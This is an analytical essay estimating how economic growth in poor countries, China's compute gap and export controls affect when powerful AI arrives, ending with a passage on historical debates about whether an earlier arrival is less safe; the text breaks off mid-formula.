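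Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia illustrates the gap. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the site's buildings can use, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimate that about 113,000 Huawei chips are in operation, equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a standard unit. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000.

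Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China but has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. The cause is a shortage of chips, since China has plenty of electricity.

DeepSeek now runs some of its models on those chips. In December 2026 it released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend processors, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports the company's claim that its live service has proved the chips can do this work to the highest standard. But running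 a finished model is easier than training a new one. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, think DeepSeek will rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028, partly because it can't buy the computing power it needs elsewhere.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year. A large part of the reason is that American export rules keep Korean memory from Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps mean that without foreign memory Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even China, with its enormous electronics industry, can't easily replace the memory South Korea supplies.

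### Would somebody else have made the chips?

Current market shares overstate how much Taiwan and South Korea have sped up AI. If both had stayed poor, chipmakers elsewhere would have served the same customers and might have made much the same chips a little later.

There is good reason to think so. American companies invented the integrated circuit, and Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips in the mid-1980s, before Korean companies undercut them. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Micron still makes memory in Hiroshima, in a factory it took over from a bankrupt Japanese rival. TSMC has not always been first, either. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in early 2026, while TSMC's first wasn't due until the third quarter, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

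But making millions of good chips is much harder than being first with one device. Counterpoint Research notes that Samsung still needs to raise the share of its 2-nanometre chips that work before it can win many orders. Intel also fell behind in the years when AI companies began to need huge numbers of processors. Its rival to TSMC's 7-nanometre generation reached large-scale production about a year after TSMC's, and its rival to the 5-nanometre generation about three years after. If the world had depended on Intel, and Intel had made the same mistakes, the best processors would have arrived one to three years later.

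It might have done better with TSMC's customers and some of its engineers, or worse, because it would have had less competition and because TSMC and Samsung helped to pay for ASML's newest machines. The answer also depends on who would have been able to design chips. In the 1980s, small designers had to borrow spare capacity from big manufacturers that sold competing products, until TSMC offered to make their chips without ever competing with them. Without this service, companies like Nvidia, which has never owned a chip factory, might have started later or not at all. But a Singaporean company began offering a similar service in the same year as TSMC, so the idea probably didn't depend on Taiwan.

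Chips would also have cost more. Chang said in 2022 that making chips in the United States costs about 50% more than in Taiwan. Manufacturing accounts for roughly a quarter of the price of an Nvidia AI processor, and most of the rest is Nvidia's margin, so making them for 50% more would raise the price by about 12%. That may be an overestimate, because an America that had kept more of its chip industry would have more experienced workers and suppliers.

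A delay of one to five years in the best chips therefore seems plausible. The delay to AI itself would be shorter, because a company can make up for older chips by linking more of them together, though they use more electricity. This effect is far larger than that of the customers added by a 10% rise in poor countries' incomes, but it came from the complete transformation of two economies over half a century.

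### Did China's rise make Americans hurry?

China could also bring powerful AI sooner by frightening its rivals. American officials have often cited China as a reason to build faster. In 2022, the White House announced a law with $39 billion for chip factories under a headline ending in "Counter China". In July 2025, the Trump administration promised quicker permits for data centres in an AI plan called *Winning the Race*.

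Companies have made similar statements. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. But its next model came out at the end of that month, about when the company had promised in December. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, a day after R1's release, too soon to be a response. Companies also have an interest in talking about China, because it helps them argue for subsidies and against regulation.

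American AI companies would still compete with one another if China had no AI industry. OpenAI loses far more business to Anthropic and Google than to DeepSeek. The rivalry with China may also be rather one-sided. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a committee of Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a tool for other goals and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, a term close in meaning to powerful AI.

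Rivalry probably matters more when somebody proposes to slow down. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says the United States could slow its progress but should make sure that China holds back too. Without a strong Chinese AI industry, an American pause would not need China's agreement. Dan Wang's *America and China*, an essay in Freedom Frequency, puts the American lead at six to nine months. A president who thinks the lead is that short will be reluctant to approve a one-year pause, even if Chinese companies could not take the lead in that time.

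The same rivalry produced export controls, which have the opposite effect, at least for China. The United States introduced them in 2022, tightened them, and then eased them in January 2026 for the H200, one of Nvidia's older AI processors, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped. It has left such sales out of its next forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). American policy isn't the only cause of the halt, because Beijing has also been blocking imports to help Chinese chipmakers.

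Chinese companies had ways around the controls. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Other companies rented chips abroad. Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips that way and used them to train its Kimi K3 model, according to reporting by The Information (summarised in Parekh 2026, *AI*).

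In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to evade the restrictions. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and Singapore, except to American-owned buyers (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). All but Singapore are developing countries. Their data centres had been helping China to keep up, so they have contributed in a small way to frontier AI without building any models of their own.

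The controls seem to slow China down. According to Parekh, DeepSeek's researchers put the gap with the best American models at three to six months, and think it could widen to nine if they can no longer train on those models' answers. More chips would narrow the gap. Selling China three million H200s in a year would exceed everything it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. It would also more than double the roughly two million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies China had at the end of 2025.

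Slowing the country in second place doesn't necessarily delay powerful AI, though. If the first powerful AI is American, its date depends on American progress, which the controls may even speed up. Nvidia's sales to China were running at nearly $10 billion a year, about 1.3% of what the four biggest technology companies plan to invest in 2026. While TSMC is short of capacity, much of the capacity those chips would have used can go to chips for American buyers. The controls slow AI at the frontier only if they make American companies and politicians feel safe enough to take their time, and there is little sign of that so far. On balance, China's rise has probably sped up American AI slightly, more by weakening the case for restraint than by changing what companies build.

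### Could India, Vietnam or Indonesia follow?

John Halstead, a researcher who has argued that donors should pay more attention to economic growth, addressed this question in 2020. He thought the worry deserved careful consideration, but found it hard to see how development in low- and middle-income countries could affect AI risk. He regarded China as "something of a special case".

The history of East Asia counts against him in one respect, because a sceptic in 1960 could have said the same about South Korea and Taiwan and would have been wrong about both. Of the hundred or so countries that were poor then, only China, South Korea and Taiwan went on to matter much to AI, but they held about a third of the people in poor countries. Nearly all of those people lived in China, so this is close to a single case, and nobody can get a reliable probability from it.

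Time is a better argument for Halstead's view. If income per person grows at a steady rate g, the time it takes to reach a target is

years = ln(target income ÷ present income) ÷ ln(1 + g)

The table uses China's present income of $14,230 as the target because China reached the frontier of AI at about that level. The present incomes are approximate.

| Country | Income per person | Assumed growth per person | Years to reach China's level | Years at 8% growth |
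|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | $2,700 | 5.5% | 31 | 22 |
| Vietnam | $4,700 | 5.5% | 21 | 14 |
| Indonesia | $5,000 | 4% | 27 | 14 |

Growth of 8% a year per person is close to what China managed in its best decades. Even at that pace, Vietnam and Indonesia would get there around 2040 and India in the late 2040s. Many forecasters expect powerful AI well before then.

India could get there sooner than the table suggests, because average income isn't a strict requirement. It has more people than China, and by a common estimate about a fifth of the world's chip designers already work there, mostly for foreign companies. DeepSeek had only a few hundred employees when it became well known. But India lacks computing power and companies willing to lose billions of dollars on training. The Indian government's shared AI computing programme had about 38,000 chips in late 2025, a third as many as Huawei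 runs at Horinger.

Chipmaking would take longer. Samsung went from newcomer to leader in memory in nine years, but a leading factory cost a few hundred million dollars then and costs more than $20 billion now. The first big chip factory of India's Tata group is designed for the 28-nanometre process, which TSMC introduced in 2011, and older ones. China has been trying to catch up since at least 2000, with far more money, and hasn't.

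Vietnam and Indonesia have even further to go. Vietnam is strong in assembling electronics and packaging chips, while Indonesia has minerals, land for data centres and a large market. Neither has an AI company near the frontier. Indonesian buyers also now need a licence for the best chips, an obstacle Taiwan and South Korea didn't face during the Cold War, when American companies were glad to sell them technology.

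If powerful AI arrives within the next 15 years, Halstead is probably right about today's poor countries. If it takes until 2050 or later, India could matter as much as China does now, and his view would be much harder to defend.

The main exception is that people can work at the frontier before their countries reach it. Wang points out that many Chinese researchers move to American AI companies for the higher pay, the computing power and the colleagues. Indian engineers have done the same for decades. Better schools in India could therefore add to AI research in California even if India had no AI industry. But this is also slow. A child born in 2026 who survives because of a malaria programme will be 22 in 2048, and very few such children will become AI researchers.

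## How many days sooner would powerful AI arrive?

On central assumptions, a lasting 10% rise in incomes across developing countries other than China would bring powerful AI forward by about 0.5 to 1.5 days, though a small delay is quite possible. A $1 billion cash programme would move the date by a few minutes at most, and more likely by seconds. These figures come from converting percentage changes in AI investment into time.

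### From more compute to an earlier date

Suppose powerful AI needs an amount F* of effective compute and the leading company now has F. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate g, the company gets there after

years to wait = ln(F* ÷ F) ÷ g

Now give the company a fraction x more effective compute from today onwards, and let growth continue at the same rate. It starts from F × (1 + x), so the wait gets shorter by

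years saved = ln(1 + x) ÷ g

In this model, the time saved doesn't depend on F*, the amount of effective compute powerful AI needs, which nobody knows. An extra 1% of effective compute saves the same amount of time whether powerful AI is three years away or thirty. It saves less time when effective compute is growing faster, because the company would soon have had the extra 1% anyway.

The continuous growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, and the rates for compute and algorithms add. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so its continuous rate is ln 5, or about 1.61. Spending figures are roughly consistent with this. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's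 threefold. A dollar also buys about 49% more computing power each year, so Anthropic's compute is growing about sixfold a year and OpenAI's about 4.5-fold.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure because companies improve their methods and add compute at the same time. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. They then compared models within families of Meta's Llama, where the bigger models use the same methods but more compute, to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone. They attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

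Estimates of yearly progress are very uncertain, ranging from none to fiftyfold. One Llama family implies fourfold progress a year and another twentyfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates about 3.5-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

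The rate of progress matters less than it seems to. With sixfold progress, g is 1.61 + 1.79 = 3.40, and 1% more effective compute saves 1.1 days. It saves 1.3 days with 3.5-fold progress and 0.9 days with tenfold progress. A good rule of thumb for this part of the effect is about one day saved for each 1% of additional effective compute.

### Money also speeds up research

In the earlier example, a 10% rise in incomes adds 0.75% to AI companies' revenue. If the companies raise investment by the same percentage and spend all of it on compute, the formula gives ln(1.0075) ÷ 3.40 = 0.0022 years, or 0.8 days.

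But companies also use compute to test new ideas, so more of it should improve their methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If extra money is spent only on compute, 1% more money speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.45%. If it is also spent on research labour, the speedup could approach 1%, but good researchers are scarce, so much of the money would go into higher salaries. An elasticity of 0.5 seems reasonable.

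With 0.75% more investment, algorithmic progress runs 0.375% faster. Over five years the extra progress adds up to 5 × 1.79 × 0.00375 = 0.034, or about 3.4% more effective compute. Dividing by 3.40 gives another 3.6 days, for a total of 4.4 days.

That is probably too high, because it assumes that a bigger research budget speeds up progress for good. If that were true, a fivefold rise in compute would more than double the pace of algorithmic progress every year, and there is no sign of anything that dramatic in the data up to 2025. The usual explanation is that good ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues include this in their model:

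dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

A stands for the efficiency of the algorithms and R for the compute that researchers use in experiments. The exponent λ measures how much more compute helps, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. After an adjustment that takes months, algorithms in this model improve at λ/β times the growth rate of compute. A company with slightly more compute therefore gets a one-off improvement in its algorithms, after which progress returns to its old pace. The whole company, chips and ideas together, has moved a little way ahead along the path it was already on:

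years saved = ln(1 + x) ÷ growth rate of compute

For 0.75% more compute, this gives 0.00747 ÷ 1.61 years, or 1.7 days. The model leaves out researchers and treats compute as the only limit on research, so it may overstate how much money helps. Still, 1.7 days looks like a better estimate than 4.4 days.

A proposal to slow AI down provides a rough check on the formula. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests capping the share of compute that companies may use to make their models more capable. In its example, a company uses 64% of its compute this way. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% divides this compute by 4.3, and the formula then gives a delay of about 11 months. The agreement is encouraging, but forecasters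 in this field share many assumptions, and Larsen and Dean call their estimate rough.

### Adding up the channels

The table adds three other effects of growth in poor countries to the effect of extra customers: more expensive capital, competition for equipment, and oil money. It uses the ranges estimated in earlier sections. The central figure for capital is half the 0.3% calculated earlier, because AI companies probably respond weakly to small changes in interest rates. All figures are for a 10% rise in incomes outside China.

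| Effect on AI investment | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| More customers | +0.24% | +0.6% | +1.3% |
| Dearer capital | −0.3% | −0.15% | 0 |
| Dearer power and equipment | −0.7% | −0.3% | 0 |
| Oil money from the Gulf | 0 | +0.1% | +0.2% |
| Total | −0.76% | +0.25% | +1.5% |
| **Change in the date** | | | |
| If ideas get harder to find | 1.7 days later | 0.6 days sooner | 3.4 days sooner |
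| If they don't, over five years | 4.5 days later | 1.5 days sooner | 8.8 days sooner |

The low and high cases each combine several unlikely assumptions that push the estimate in the same direction, so the true figure is probably well between the two. The central case is a small difference between larger numbers. If equipment makers take twice as long to expand as assumed, the total falls to about zero, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

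If Chinese incomes also rise by 10%, the customer effect grows from 0.6% to about 1.4% of worldwide AI investment, which would bring powerful AI roughly three days sooner. But much of that money would go to Chinese companies, which are months behind the leaders, so their extra investment would do less to change when someone first builds powerful AI.

An India as rich as China would have a larger effect. Its customers could add about 10% to AI revenue and perhaps 8% to investment, which by the formula would bring powerful AI two and a half weeks sooner. But India would take at least two decades to become that rich, and the estimate leaves out any Indian AI companies and researchers, who would probably matter more than the customers.

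### A $1 billion cash programme

The best evidence on what cash does to a poor economy as a whole comes from Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*. They studied a programme in Siaya County, a poor rural area in western Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households. The money came to about three-quarters of what such a household spends in a year. (One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly.)

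Most studies of cash transfers compare people who get money with people who don't, which misses what happens when recipients spend the money at their neighbours' shops. Egger and colleagues therefore randomised twice. They first divided the area's 653 villages into 68 groups and randomly chose which groups would get more cash. They then randomly chose which villages would receive money, two-thirds of them in the high-cash groups and one-third in the low-cash groups. In the chosen villages, every household with a thatched roof, a simple sign of poverty, could take part.

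Eighteen months after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have, mainly because they earned more in wages. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average. Egger and colleagues think many small businesses had time to spare. A mill owner who spends half the day waiting for customers can grind more maize without buying another mill. Each dollar of transfers raised local economic activity by about $2.50.

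At that rate, a $1 billion programme would add $2.5 billion of output. This is 0.012% of the $20.8 trillion that developing countries outside China produced in 2024, or about 1/830 of the 10% rise. If its effect on customers were proportional and the gain were permanent, powerful AI would arrive three to eight minutes sooner.

Even that is an upper bound, because the $2.5 billion comes once rather than every year. In the worked example, the $2.5 billion would add about $510,000 to AI companies' revenue. If that revenue sped up algorithmic research for a year and none of the gain faded, powerful AI would arrive about 75 seconds sooner. If ideas get harder to find, most of the gain would disappear within a few years.

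The recipients also buy less AI than the worked example assumes. Each person in such a household spends around $310 a year, while average income in developing countries outside China is $3,900. With an income elasticity of 1.5, the share of their spending that goes to AI would be less than a third of that for someone on the average income, which cuts the estimate from 75 seconds to about 20. In practice, people in thatched-roof homes in Siaya probably spend nothing on AI.

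The multiplier of 2.5 also might not hold for a programme almost a hundred times as large as the one in Siaya. If all the money went to one country, businesses might run out of spare time and raise their prices instead of selling more. Spreading the money over many countries would avoid some of these price rises.

Counting the donors' reduced spending could even reverse the result. Americans provide roughly $34 billion a year of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, or a little over $1 for every $1,000 of US GDP. If the donors would otherwise have spent their $1 billion like average Americans, AI companies would lose about $1.1 million, twice what they gain in Kenya. Many donors would have given the money to another charity instead, so cash transfers don't necessarily delay AI. But the effect in Kenya is small enough that other small effects could easily outweigh it.

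### How long the money takes to matter

Cash reaches the economy quickly. In Siaya, recipients got a small first payment, half of the rest two months later and the other half six months after that. A health programme affects the economy much more slowly. Malaria kills mostly young children, and a two-year-old saved by a bed net in 2026 turns 18 in 2042. Until then her family has another child to feed and send to school, which doesn't increase its spending on AI. Malaria control also prevents illness among adults and schoolchildren, so some of the economic benefit comes sooner.

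Building data centres and training models adds a further delay. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and training a model on its chips takes months more. Revenue from 2027 might therefore affect a model that appears around 2030. Companies can shorten this delay by borrowing against future sales, as Anthropic did. It announced a $50 billion building programme when its revenue was under $9 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

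Whether these delays matter depends on when powerful AI arrives. Many current forecasts use a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Extending Ho and colleagues' trend gives a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a plausible range of about 3 to 30 weeks. Whitfill and colleagues expect models to manage month-long software tasks in 2029 if compute keeps growing at its past rate, or in 2033 if it grows only as fast as OpenAI was projecting in 2025. For models that succeed 80% of the time, the slower compute growth delays this milestone by seven years.

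A model that can do a month of programming isn't necessarily powerful AI, because much intellectual work has no clear test of success. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, notes that a fully general AI would have no limit on the length of the tasks it could do, so the trend must bend upwards at some point if it leads to such a system. These forecasts also predate 2026, when progress seems to have sped up. Powerful AI around 2030 is therefore a serious possibility, and so is a date well into the 2030s or later.

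The next table shows how much the result depends on the arrival date. It assumes that incomes outside China start rising in January 2027 and are 10% higher after ten years, that revenue takes two and a half years to affect a finished model, and that ideas get harder to find. It counts only the effect of extra customers and uses the investment response from the worked example.

| Powerful AI arrives at the end of | Extra income that has had time to matter | Powerful AI arrives sooner by |
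|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0.5% | 2 hours |
| 2033 | 4.5% | 18 hours |
| 2045 | 10% | 1.7 days |

The child saved in 2026 has no effect in the first two rows and almost none in the third.

Competition for capital and turbines begins before the extra revenue arrives, because countries have to build before they get richer. In the 2033 case, customers and oil money would add about 0.3% to AI investment on the central assumptions, while more expensive capital and equipment would reduce it by 0.45%. Powerful AI would then arrive about seven hours later. So if timelines are short, faster growth in poor countries may delay powerful AI slightly.

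### What could overturn the estimate?

Each extra dollar would matter more if computing power grew more slowly. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, partly because the leading AI companies still use less than half of the world's AI chips and can take a larger share, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains. Once they can no longer increase their share, fourfold growth would require world spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year. This spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

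Longer training runs have contributed about a third of past growth in training compute. Epoch AI expects them to reach their most useful length, around nine months, by about 2027. If spending stopped growing and better chips alone increased compute by 49% a year, 0.75% more investment would bring powerful AI 6.8 days sooner instead of 1.7. Slower compute growth would probably also delay powerful AI, giving poor countries more time to grow.

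For now, though, extra money may speed up AI less than these calculations suggest. Epoch AI studied nearly $50 billion of loans for Anthropic's building programme and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Chips are in shorter supply than money, and the price of renting them rose by about 30% in early 2026. When the supply of chips is fixed, a company with more money can outbid others, but the industry gets no more chips. If only a third of extra spending became extra compute, the 1.7 days would shrink to about 14 hours.

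Better algorithms could matter more than money. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, says in 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer. Outsiders had generally assumed more. If he is right, the estimate of fivefold growth in training compute may be too high for recent years.

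If researchers would have had the same ideas at the same time with slightly less money, only the first effect remains, and 0.75% more investment brings powerful AI 0.8 days sooner. But both men consider compute important for AI research, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource. A company can use little compute for each finished model but a lot for the experiments that showed how to train it.

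*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the research organisation METR, examined how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Tadepalli reports METR's conclusion that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration. He argues that the AI share falls below 50% after allowing for the extra compute that Anthropic would have bought to keep its faster researchers busy. If he is right, money still matters a great deal. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

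Some improvements also work better with more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of money from the effect of ideas. In an experiment Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at a very small scale and 26 times as efficient with thirty times more compute. Progress that looks like new ideas may therefore come partly from using a few old ones at a larger scale. Davidson (2026) accepts in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithms behave like this. But he thinks it distorts companies' own measurements of progress only slightly, because they probably take them every few months, before compute has grown much.

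The formula also assumes smooth progress, but progress can jump suddenly. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gained about as much on a broad index of capabilities in two months as earlier models had gained in six. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds a similar break in OpenAI's models, whose errors in predicting text have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Kaplan notes that this measure leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems. But if effective compute is now growing faster, each extra 1% saves less time.

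If AI improves in jumps, the effect is less predictable, but its average doesn't change much. Suppose a company releases a new model every 180 days and extra investment puts its progress one day ahead. Usually the same release crosses the threshold for powerful AI and the date doesn't change. About once in 180 times, the extra day is just enough for the previous release to cross it, and powerful AI arrives 180 days sooner, which keeps the average at one day.

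A lasting change in the rate of progress would matter far more than a change in its level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimates that AI would become able to do month-long tasks 0.6 years later if models' time horizons were half as long as measured, but 4.8 years later if horizons took twice as long to double. Growth in poor countries mostly affects the level. Even if their incomes grew one percentage point faster every year, AI companies' revenue would grow only about 0.075 points faster, while the companies' compute grows several-fold each year. To change the rate noticeably, a country would have to become a serious competitor in AI, as China did.

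## Would an earlier date leave the world less safe?

An earlier date probably makes the world slightly less safe if powerful AI is the main danger and safety research is making steady progress. On moderately pessimistic assumptions, each day sooner that powerful AI arrives lowers humanity's chance of survival by about 11 in a million. But an earlier date could be safer if other dangers are large, or if researchers can do most of the useful safety work only once powerful AI exists.

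### Why growth might favour unsafe AI

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI safety, asked whether slower economic growth might be good news. He wasn't hostile to growth, which he regarded as a huge part of human welfare, and his worry was only about its effect on AI. His argument has four premises, the last of which he left mostly implicit:

1. The future depends mainly on whether the first AI that can greatly improve itself has goals that are good for people.
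2. Economic growth brings more money and people into AI research of every kind, including safety research.
3. Safety research needs more serial time than the rest of AI research does.
4. No other effect of growth on the distant future is large enough to outweigh this one.

The third premise came from how he expected the research to proceed. He thought safety would require a mathematical theory of how an AI can rewrite itself without changing its goals, and that researchers would have to build this theory one insight at a time. He thought people could build an unsafe AI without such a theory. Thousands of them could develop its parts separately, and computing power could make up for gaps in their understanding.

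An example with invented numbers shows how this could matter. Suppose safety research takes 20 consecutive steps of one year each, however many people work on it, while building powerful AI takes 300,000 person-years of work that can be divided among any number of people. With 10,000 researchers building it, powerful AI takes 30 years, and the safety research is finished ten years before it arrives. If growth doubles the number of researchers in both fields, powerful AI takes 15 years, but the safety research still takes 20 and finishes five years too late.

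Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that a richer world would spend more on safety research. He argued that it would also spend more on AI research in general, and that extra money helps that research more because the work is easier to divide among researchers. But he did not propose trying to slow the economy, and he expected such attempts to have very small effects.

### Does growth make research less serial?

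Katja Grace, another researcher on AI's long-term effects, granted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but thought he had this effect backwards. She argued that if the population stays the same, economic growth lets each person get more done in a lifetime, so one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel. For example, self-driving cars and better coffee lids give researchers more time to think.

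This is a good reply when growth makes safety researchers more productive. If they work 10% faster and powerful AI arrives 10% sooner, they complete about as many steps before it arrives as they would have otherwise. But some thinking doesn't speed up much when a researcher has more free time, and growth in poor countries hardly affects researchers' productivity.

### Is the argument too unlikely to matter?

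Paul Christiano, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, thought the argument depended on too many claims. He listed five:

- Whether AI is safe matters more for the future than anything else.
- Powerful AI will come quite soon, and relevant work has already begun.
- Safety depends mainly on a theory of how to keep an AI's goals stable.
- The main difficulty of that theory is its need for serial time.
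- A 1% boost to the economy noticeably changes how much AI research people do in parallel.

He gave each of these at most a 50% chance, and all five together less than 1%. Even if the whole argument were right, he guessed that each year of 1% higher productivity would make the future only 0.002% worse. The expected loss is therefore less than 0.00002% of the future's value.

Yudkowsky replied that Christiano had made a simple argument look improbable by splitting it up, and that one can do this to almost anything, including events that have already happened. He considered the second claim irrelevant and treated the third and fourth as one. He gave odds of 5 or 10 to 1 in favor of the first claim, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 for the combined one, and at least 10 to 1 for the last. Together these give a probability of about 50% to 65% that all three are true. With Christiano's figure for the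 harm, the expected loss would be about 0.001% of the future's value, at least fifty times Christiano's estimate.

Yudkowsky also thought the size of the effect didn't matter. He was asking whether growth was good or bad news for the distant future, so even a tiny harm counted. His argument depends on his fourth premise, that growth has no larger benefit to offset the harm. Christiano thought it did have one. Growth speeds up most things people are trying to do, such as teaching, research and government. It speeds up accidents, wars and the exhaustion of resources less, because people aren't trying to bring those about. So a faster-growing world should suffer fewer wars on its way to any given technology.

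Suppose the yearly chance of a major war is 0.5% and powerful AI is 20 years away. If everything people intend happens 1% faster, AI arrives about ten weeks sooner, and the chance of a major war before then falls by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Christiano thought effects like this were several orders of magnitude larger than the harm Yudkowsky described. Yudkowsky asked exactly how growth would help someone decide whether to switch on a dangerous AI, since that person would face the same decision sooner and with less time to think. Christiano answered that people would be better educated and under less pressure from wars and other crises.

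Neither of them had evidence for the sizes. Christiano (2014), in *On progress and prosperity*, argued that progress in general does little for the very distant future, because it brings problems forward almost as fast as it brings the means to solve them. Faster progress in the nineteenth century would have made life better for people at the time, but much the same things would have happened afterwards, only earlier. He thought reducing poverty was good for people over the next 200 years but saw little reason to expect it to improve the very long run. He considered it about ten times as important to change *which* kinds of knowledge advance first.

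### Dangers that grow with waiting

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a lever that speeds up or slows down all large-scale development, including technology, politics and culture, while daily life continues at its usual pace. Whether to pull the lever depends on the kind of danger people face.

State risk builds up for as long as a condition lasts. Each year that countries keep nuclear weapons on alert brings some chance of nuclear war, so anyone worried mainly about state risk should want to reach a safer condition quickly. Transition risk comes from making a change, and going faster doesn't necessarily reduce it. Crossing a minefield faster doesn't reduce the number of mines in your path, and you may step less carefully.

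Bostrom thought the risk from AI came mainly from the transition to it, and that remaining in the present world carried little risk. If technology stood still for ten years, he expected very little chance of a catastrophe that ended humanity or permanently ruined its future. Ten more years of preparation could make the arrival of AI considerably safer, so on this view a delay is worthwhile.

He may have underestimated the state risk. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading notes on the book, reports an objection by Kenzi Amodei based on the "Great Filter". This is the idea that something must stop most planets from producing civilisations that spread through space, since astronomers see none. An AI that destroyed its makers might well spread through space too, so it would not explain why astronomers see nothing. The filter could instead be some other danger that humanity has yet to meet.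 But it might also be something humanity has already passed, such as the origin of life, so this is weak evidence about the risk in any particular decade.

### A model in which faster is safer

Economists have since turned Bostrom's lever into mathematics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a hazard rate, the chance per year that human activity causes a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Adding up the hazard rate over all future years gives the cumulative risk, and

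chance of survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

In their first model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Cumulative risk is then the sum, over all technology levels, of

hazard rate at that level × time spent at that level

In this model, faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology without changing the hazard rate at that level, so it can't raise the total risk. It improves the odds of surviving until technology makes the world safe, but if that never happens, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping is the worst choice because any constant hazard, however small, eventually causes a catastrophe.

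This leaves open why technology should ever make the world safe. In the second model, people can give up part of their potential income for safety, for example by banning a profitable but dangerous product. If A is the level of technology, which also sets potential income, and x is the share of that income they consume, the hazard rate is proportional to

A^α × x^β

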